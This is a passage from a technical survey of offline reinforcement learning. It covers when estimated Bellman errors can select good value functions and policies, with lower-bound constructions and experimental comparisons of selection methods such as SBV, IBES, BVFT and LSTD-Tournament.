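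Fitted Q-iteration doesn't directly control the Bellman error. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and that all rewards are zero. Suppose also that the log has rows only from state 1. Each round sets the value at state 1 to $\gamma$ times the previous value at state 2, but doesn't constrain the new value at state 2. If that value changes from 0 to 1 between rounds, the Bellman error on the log is 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Residual minimisation returns a function with zero error on the same log. Neither method has a useful policy guarantee here, because the log doesn't cover state 2. With good coverage, fitted Q-iteration does achieve a small Bellman error, but only because it approaches $Q^*$.

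### Learning the optimal Q-function under partial coverage

Version-space pessimism needs a class that contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy, but many practical algorithms, including Q-learning, approximate only $Q^*$. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that a class that contains $Q^*$ and is complete under the Bellman optimality operator is not enough when the data covers only the optimal policy. Whether it was enough had been an open question.

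The construction has a start state with two actions, whose rewards are 0 or 1 with means $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$. The action with the slightly higher mean leads to a random state in a hidden group $B$, and the other leads to a random state in a hidden group $A$. Every state in $A$ leads to a final state $s_A$, and every state in $B$ leads to a final state $s_B$. Each final state has three actions, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Action $z$ gives reward 1 at $s_B$ and 0 at $s_A$. At $s_A$, one of $x$ and $y$ gives reward 1 and the other gives $-2$, but the log contains only $z$, so the learner can't tell which is which.

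With optimal play, both final states are worth 1, so every state in the two groups has the same optimal value. Four functions are enough to satisfy realizability and completeness, and the log covers the optimal policy with a coefficient of 2. The only safe final action is $z$, and it pays only after the better first action. A learner that can't identify this action loses about half a point on average. To identify it, the learner must either detect the difference $\Delta$ in the rewards or see the same group state twice in the log. For a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, any algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of

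$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\left\{\sqrt S,\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

transitions, where $S$ is the number of states. In most problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ costs only $\Delta$. Here it costs a constant amount, because the optimal values assume good play at $s_A$, and the log doesn't show how to play well there. A similar bound holds for logs of whole trajectories, with an extra limit that grows exponentially in the number of steps.

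The version-space guarantee is consistent with this. A policy that always ends with $z$ has value 1 from group $B$ and 0 from group $A$, so a class containing the policy's Q-function would have to encode the hidden groups. The following table shows how the result relates to earlier ones.

| Class contains | Completeness | Log covers | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | under $T$ | all candidate policies | yes |
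| $Q^\pi$ for every $\pi$ | none | all candidate policies | no |
| $Q^\pi$ for every $\pi$ | under every $T^\pi$ | comparison policy | yes |
| $Q^*$, linear class | under $T$ | comparison policy | yes |
| $Q^*$, general class | under $T$ | optimal policy | no |

Liu and colleagues conclude that narrowing down $Q^*$ and choosing a policy that is safe for every remaining function are separate problems. Completeness solves only the first. With it, the usual version space of functions with small corrected loss contains $Q^*$, and all its members have small average residuals on the states that $\pi^*$ visits. A class of weight functions that contains the density ratio of $\pi^*$ can also solve the first problem.

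The choice of pessimism matters for the decision problem. Suppose two functions remain for a single state with two actions. The first function gives the actions values 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common rule for $Q^*$ methods selects the function with the lowest optimal value and follows its greedy policy. Here it picks the second action, which loses 1 if the first function is correct. The first action has the better worst case and loses at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' algorithm extends this worst-case choice to sequential problems by choosing a probability distribution over policies that does well in every environment consistent with the version space.

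They prove that the decision problem is solvable under any of three conditions:

- In every state, the best action is better than the next best by at least $\Delta$. With $H$ steps, completeness and a suitably tuned algorithm, the results imply a sample size of order $H^5C\ln(|F||G|/\delta)/(\Delta^2\varepsilon^2)$. The dependence on $\Delta$ matches the lower bound when $S$ is very large.
- Actions are continuous, and value falls off at a known minimum rate away from the best action. For example, if $Q^*$ is linear and the action features lie on a circle, the loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best action. Each policy's values must also vary smoothly with the features.
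- The objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which makes the optimal policy unique and stable. The required sample size is then of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, where earlier work had $1/\varepsilon^4$, though that work measured the loss without the penalty.

The constants in the penalised case are very large. For a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\alpha$, the bound multiplies the root of the estimation error by $3(1+4H/\alpha)(1+H^3/\alpha)$, which exceeds 120,000 for $H = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. Even so, the result led to the first sample-size guarantee beyond small tabular problems for conservative Q-learning, a popular offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions that don't appear in the logged data.

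A penalty on actions doesn't by itself keep a policy within the logged states. Jiang and Xie note that the usual penalty uses the logarithm of the ratio between the learned and the logged action probabilities. A logarithm grows slowly, so a trajectory that is 1,000 times as likely under the learned policy as under the logging policy adds only about 6.9 to the penalty, before the penalty's weight is applied.

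## How well estimated Bellman errors select value functions in experiments

The guarantees depend on conditions that an analyst can rarely verify, and their constants are too large for most real logs, so experiments are needed to show whether the estimated Bellman error selects good value functions in practice. By 2022, several groups had tried this method with poor results, and many researchers had given up on it. Later work traced some of these failures to poor estimates, but others would have occurred even with the exact Bellman error.

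### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

The best-known criticism is in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022). Its main example starts from the true value function and adds 1 at every state and action. The prediction rises by 1 and the target by $\gamma$, so the residual is $1-\gamma$ everywhere. Adding $+1$ or $-1$ at random instead gives value errors of the same size, but the average size of the residual is then 1, which is 100 times as large when $\gamma = 0.99$.

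The residual equals the value error at the current state and action minus $\gamma$ times the average value error at the next state and action, so errors that neighbouring states share mostly cancel. When the data come from the policy itself, the average absolute value error can be between $1/(1+\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average absolute residual, or about 0.5 to 100 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. The upper limit is the factor from the telescoping identity, so the example doesn't contradict the theory. A small enough Bellman error still guarantees accurate values, but ranking two functions with moderate Bellman errors by those errors can easily put them in the wrong order.

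Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training value functions on a million transitions from the target policy itself, in robot-control tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. The simulator and the policy are both deterministic, so the squared TD loss equals the Bellman error and needs no helper class. Minimising it gave the lowest Bellman error on test data but usually the least accurate values. Fitted Q-evaluation had the second-lowest Bellman error, and regression on observed returns had the highest.

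They then repeated the test with logs from noisy versions of the policy. In the table, the noise level is both the probability of a random action and the standard deviation of the noise added to actions. Value errors are fractions of the average true value.

| Task and log | Bellman error, residual minimisation | Value error | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
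| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Cancellation is the likely explanation in the experiments without noise, where the log is large and covers the target policy well. With noise, coverage also fails, because Fujimoto and colleagues designed the noise so that every logged action differs from the one the target policy would take. The targets then depend on values at state-action pairs that never appear as inputs in the log. Residual minimisation can adjust those values to match its predictions, whereas fitted Q-evaluation holds its targets fixed while it fits each function.

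On data from the target policy, however, Bellman error and value error correlated strongly among functions trained by the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this is because such functions have similar biases. Bellman error may therefore be safer for comparing training runs of one algorithm than for comparing different algorithms.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduces the mismatch with 2,000 transitions from a model of capital accumulation. The transitions all come from the optimal policy, but the value error is averaged over all 4,795 feasible state-action pairs, so poor coverage alone could explain the result.

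### Tuning the second regression

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic a year later in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*. They suggested that earlier tests had failed because the estimates were inaccurate, the logs lacked variety, or every candidate's Bellman error was too large.

A four-state process with 30 candidate functions illustrates the problem of uniformly bad candidates. Among candidates with a larger Bellman error than the zero function, choosing the one with the smallest error gave a return of 0.185, while the best choice gave 0.953. When the set also included functions with low Bellman error, the top choices were all close to optimal.

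Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV) is a carefully tuned version of the plug-in estimate. It puts 80 per cent of the trajectories in a training set, which is used to fit both the candidates and the second regressions. The rest form a validation set, which is used to tune each regression by its squared loss and to compute the estimate. This tuning is possible because each regression has fixed targets.

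The first test problem was balancing a bicycle, which involves little noise and delayed rewards, with 120,000 transitions per log. The second was a simulated mobile-health trial with a lot of noise and only 750 transitions per log. SBV did well on both. The squared TD loss did well on the bicycle and badly on the health problem, as expected from its noise bias. Weighted importance sampling did well on the health problem but badly on the bicycle, because it gave almost every bicycle policy an estimate of zero.

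The results of fitted Q-evaluation depended heavily on its settings. On the bicycle problem, its top three policies had an average standardised value of 0.239 with one setting and 0.878 with another. On the health problem, the averages were 0 and 0.984. An analyst who has only logged data has no simple way to know which setting to use.

The largest test used four Atari games, with three logs of 12.5 million transitions each per game and 100 candidate networks per log. The table gives the average return of the five highest-ranked policies, scaled so that 0 per cent is the worst possible five and 100 per cent is the best.

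| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD loss | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (one log per game) | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

SBV had a higher average than the squared TD loss in every game, but their ranges over the three logs overlapped in every game except Seaquest. The sample was large, and held-out loss guided the choice of helper network, but nobody measured how well the data covered the candidate policies. The results also depended on the candidates, half of which came from a deeper network that reached low Bellman errors when training stopped early. When SBV could choose only from the shallower network's functions, it picked much worse ones than the best available.

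In theory, it is better to train the candidates and fit the helpers on separate data. Zitovsky and colleagues tested this by fitting the helpers on an independent set half the size, and the helpers' validation loss went up. The benefit of more data outweighed any bias from using it twice. The main drawback of SBV is computing time, which was almost a week per Atari log on six A100 GPUs, compared with under ten minutes for the smaller problems.

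*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objected that choosing the helper class is itself an unsolved model-selection problem. Comparing held-out losses solves the practical part of this problem by finding the best of several helper classes, but it can't show that any of them contains $Tf$.

### Predicting the residual instead of the target

The dual form of the estimate needs a helper function to predict the residual $f - Tf$, which should be easier than predicting $Tf$ when the candidate $f$ is nearly right. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). Their method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), fits neural networks of several sizes to the TD errors, keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss, and inserts it into the dual formula.

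The experiments compared methods on Cartpole, on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum, and on random versions of both. The candidate value functions came from conservative Q-learning with different settings, and the logs gave good coverage. With enough data, all the methods based on Bellman errors reached the same performance. IBES needed fewer episodes to reach it than SBV or a version of IBES that predicted $Tf$.

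The size of the helper network also mattered. In the random environments, a network with 32 hidden units per layer led to poor selections even with a large log, as we would expect if the class were too small to represent the residuals. A network with 256 units did well on large logs but needed more data. Choosing the size by held-out loss was generally at least as good as either fixed size.

### Tests of the BVFT tournament

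BVFT replaces the neural helper with averages over groups of state-action pairs to which both candidates assign similar values. Zhang and Jiang made BVFT practical in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its one free setting is how coarsely to round the values. If the rounding is so fine that every row is in its own group, each group average is that row's target, and the score equals the root of the squared TD loss. Very coarse rounding adds other errors. Zhang and Jiang therefore try a range of rounding levels and keep the one with the lowest loss, which in their tests did about as well as the best fixed level chosen in hindsight.

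With 50,000 transitions, BVFT almost always beat the squared TD loss by a wide margin on five Atari games and four simple control tasks. The control tasks included CartPole and Pendulum, where the squared TD loss has no noise bias because the dynamics are deterministic. Zhang and Jiang saw a similar pattern in a version of Taxi, a small grid task where they could compute the exact Bellman error. On Atari, fitted Q-evaluation matched BVFT when it had a million transitions, about 20 times as many, but did much worse with fewer.

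The theoretical guarantee for BVFT can't explain this success, because it would require far more than 50,000 rows of data. It also assumes that some candidate is close to $Q^*$. In three MuJoCo tasks, the algorithms trained a policy and a value function together. The value functions were often poor, and no method that relied on them consistently beat random ranking.

Replacing these value functions with the output of fitted Q-evaluation, trained on a million transitions, restored good performance, but ranking policies directly by the new values worked just as well. A policy-evaluation version of BVFT was more useful for tuning fitted Q-evaluation. It chose among several settings for each policy, and in all three tasks the resulting value estimates were more accurate than those from the best single setting.

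Later tests have been less favourable to BVFT. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that it performed much like the squared TD loss, and the two methods' curves overlapped in three of their four environments. They attribute the similarity to rounding so fine that the methods become equivalent.

### Selecting a policy is as hard as evaluating one

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that selection is no easier than evaluation in the worst case, even though selection requires only finding the best candidate, not estimating each candidate's value accurately.

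Suppose we want to estimate the value of a policy $\pi$, which lies between 0 and $V$, but only have a method for selecting between policies. We add a new start state with two actions. One gives a known reward $r$ and ends the process, and the other leads into the original process, where we follow $\pi$. The value of $\pi$ is at most about $r$ if the method selects the first action, and at least about $r$ if it selects the second. Starting with $r = V/2$ and halving the interval each time, we can find the value to within 1 per cent of $V$ in about seven selections. So any selection method that needed very little data would give an evaluation method that needed little more.

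Lower bounds for evaluation thus also apply to selection. For some processes with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, every selection method needs at least on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate. Selection can still be easier in particular cases, such as when all candidates are equally good and any choice is correct.

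Selection by Bellman error avoids this bound under two conditions. The log must cover every candidate policy and the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most $C$, and some candidate must have a Bellman error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$. If the selected function's Bellman error is within $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ of the smallest, its policy falls short of the best candidate by at most

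$$2H\sqrt{C\left(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}}\right)}.$$

More data reduces only $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. With $H = 10$, $C = 2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} = 0.01$, the bound is 2.8 even with unlimited data, while the largest possible return is 10. Selecting by Bellman error can also reject a good policy. For example, the greedy policy of $100\,Q^*$ is optimal, but the function's Bellman error is generally huge, so selection would favor $Q^*$ plus some random noise, whose greedy policy may be worse.

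These conditions are stricter than those for fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't need coverage of the optimal policy or a nearly optimal candidate. When the stricter conditions hold, Bellman-error selection can need less data, for example if a small helper class predicts the residuals well.

In the experiments, fitted Q-evaluation generally did very well with large logs that covered all the candidates. IBES did better when the log also contained trajectories from a nearly optimal policy, especially on Cartpole, and often outperformed fitted Q-evaluation when data were scarce. Fitted Q-evaluation sometimes greatly overestimated the value of one policy, while IBES sometimes chose a function with a low Bellman error but a mediocre policy. Using fitted Q-evaluation to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose among them gave consistently good results.

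Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also tested selection on Atari, using half a million transitions to train candidates for Breakout and Seaquest and another half million to select among them. None of IBES, fitted Q-evaluation or their combination consistently beat a random choice. In Breakout, IBES tended to select networks from early in training, whose values and estimated Bellman errors were both small in magnitude. Probably none of the candidates was close to optimal, and coverage may also have been poor.

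This seems to conflict with SBV's success on the same two games. But Zitovsky and colleagues had 12.5 times as many transitions in total and candidates with lower Bellman errors. They also measured the average of five selected policies instead of the regret of one. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

### Tests where the true value function is a candidate

When every candidate comes from a training run, it is hard to tell whether a failure is due to the selection method or the candidates. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) remove this uncertainty by taking the candidates from simulators. They make 15 versions of the simulated robot Hopper with different gravity or noise, and treat one as the real environment. Each version gives a candidate Q-function for the target policy, and the one from the version treated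 as real is correct.

The selection methods use each candidate function's value only at the logged state-action pairs and at the states that follow, so no network has to represent these functions. For 3,200 transitions, this means computing 6,400 values per candidate, each an average over 128 simulated runs of up to 1,024 steps.

Applying each simulator's Bellman operator to each candidate value function can also give a complete helper class. Apart from simulation error, realizability and completeness therefore both hold here, though they almost never do in practice.

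Even so, the regression-based estimates were less reliable than a simpler method, LSTD-Tournament, which surprised Liu, Zhao and colleagues. They tested both the plug-in and the subtraction form, with five candidates. The sample size may have been the problem. For five candidates and 95 per cent confidence, their bound on the error of the selected value with the plug-in form is at least

$$\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{152\,\ln 400}{3200}} \approx \frac{0.53\,V}{1-\gamma},$$

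even with perfect coverage. This is more than the largest possible return for any $\gamma$ above about 0.47.

To score a candidate, LSTD-Tournament averages the candidate's TD errors, weighted by the values of each candidate in turn, and takes the largest absolute average. It does not estimate the Bellman error, and it relies on the assumptions of LSTDQ, applied to pairs of candidates. BVFT gave mostly the same results as the squared TD loss, as it did in the tests of IBES.

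Liu, Zhao and colleagues controlled the candidates, so they could also vary the difficulty of selection. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by an intermediate amount. If they are nearly identical, any choice is good, and if they are very different, the wrong ones are easy to spot. Errors grew at a similar rate for all methods as the candidates became less like the real environment. For most methods, errors fell as more of the logged data came from the target policy.

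In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues improved on LSTD-Tournament by multiplying the TD errors by differences between candidates. Write $h = f_i - f_j$. The score of $f_i$ against $f_j$ is

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n h(s_t,a_t)\left(f_i(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f_i(s_t',\pi)\right)\right| - \frac14\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n h(s_t,a_t)\left(h(s_t,a_t)-\gamma h(s_t',\pi)\right)\right|,$$

and the method, pairwise Bellman validation, chooses the candidate whose worst score is lowest. If $f_j$ is the true function, $h$ is exactly the value error of $f_i$. The second term limits the influence of comparisons with very bad candidates.

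In the three-state process, the estimated Bellman error could not distinguish $Q = (0.45, 0, 1)$ from $f' = (0.9, 0.5, 1.5)$ when these two functions were also the only helpers. With unlimited data, the worst pairwise score is 0.075 for $f'$ and 0 for $Q$, so the new method correctly chooses $Q$.

When $f_j$ is the best candidate, the guarantee requires the absolute value of the average inside the second term to be at least a fixed fraction of the mean square of $h$. In the earlier process with functions $(\theta, 3\theta, 3\theta)$, this condition fails at the same mix of rows that made LSTDQ's matrix zero.

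The table gives the mean absolute error of the selected policy value. The Hopper errors are in units of return. DeepOPE is a benchmark of robot-control policies, and its errors are fractions of the range of policy values in each environment. Fitted Q-evaluation produced the 60 candidate value functions for each DeepOPE case.

| Method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
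| Pairwise Bellman validation | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD loss | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The squared TD loss performed worst in every column, and poor coverage roughly doubled or tripled the errors of all the methods. On DeepOPE, the differences between the three better methods are negligible compared with an error of about 60 per cent of the range. This comparison doesn't include a regression-corrected Bellman error, because fitting a separate regression for every candidate can take a lot of computation.

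*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) tests two criteria that avoid the second regression by using weighted averages of the Bellman residual on held-out data. It finds that even these criteria need not rank candidate value functions in the same order as value error does.

### What an analyst can check

The held-out loss of the second regression is the easiest check. For one candidate $f$, the difference between the expected losses of two fitted helpers is

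$$L(g_1;f)-L(g_2;f) = \|g_1-Tf\|_\mu^2-\|g_2-Tf\|_\mu^2.$$

If $g_2$ has a held-out loss 0.1 lower than $g_1$, then the squared distance from $g_1$ to $Tf$ is at least 0.1, apart from sampling error. With the subtraction form, an estimate based on $g_1$ would be too low by at least that much, so it makes sense to try linear models, trees and networks of several sizes, and keep the one with the lowest held-out loss. A helper with a higher held-out loss than the candidate needs more work. These comparisons are valid only when the candidate is fixed, because the noise depends on it.

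If the loss stops improving as the helpers get larger, that is encouraging but doesn't prove completeness. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, all practical helpers would miss the same hidden pattern, and their losses would agree.

It also helps to repeat the whole ranking with different helper classes and random seeds. If the winner changes, the data don't support a choice between the leading candidates. The zero function is a useful benchmark because its Bellman error is the mean square of the expected immediate reward. If no candidate has a clearly smaller error than the zero function, the toy example of Zitovsky and colleagues suggests that the ranking may be meaningless, and the analyst should train better candidates first.

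Coverage is the hardest to check. One option is to estimate the weights $w = d^\pi/\mu$ and compute the relative effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For exact weights and a large log, this is the reciprocal of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(d^\pi/\mu)^2]$, the coverage coefficient from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. In their experiments, van der Laan and colleagues discard estimated weights using a cutoff of 5 per cent, which corresponds to a coefficient of 20. A low value is a clear warning of poor coverage, but a high value is weaker evidence of good coverage, because weights on logged rows give no information about states that the policy would visit and the log doesn't contain.
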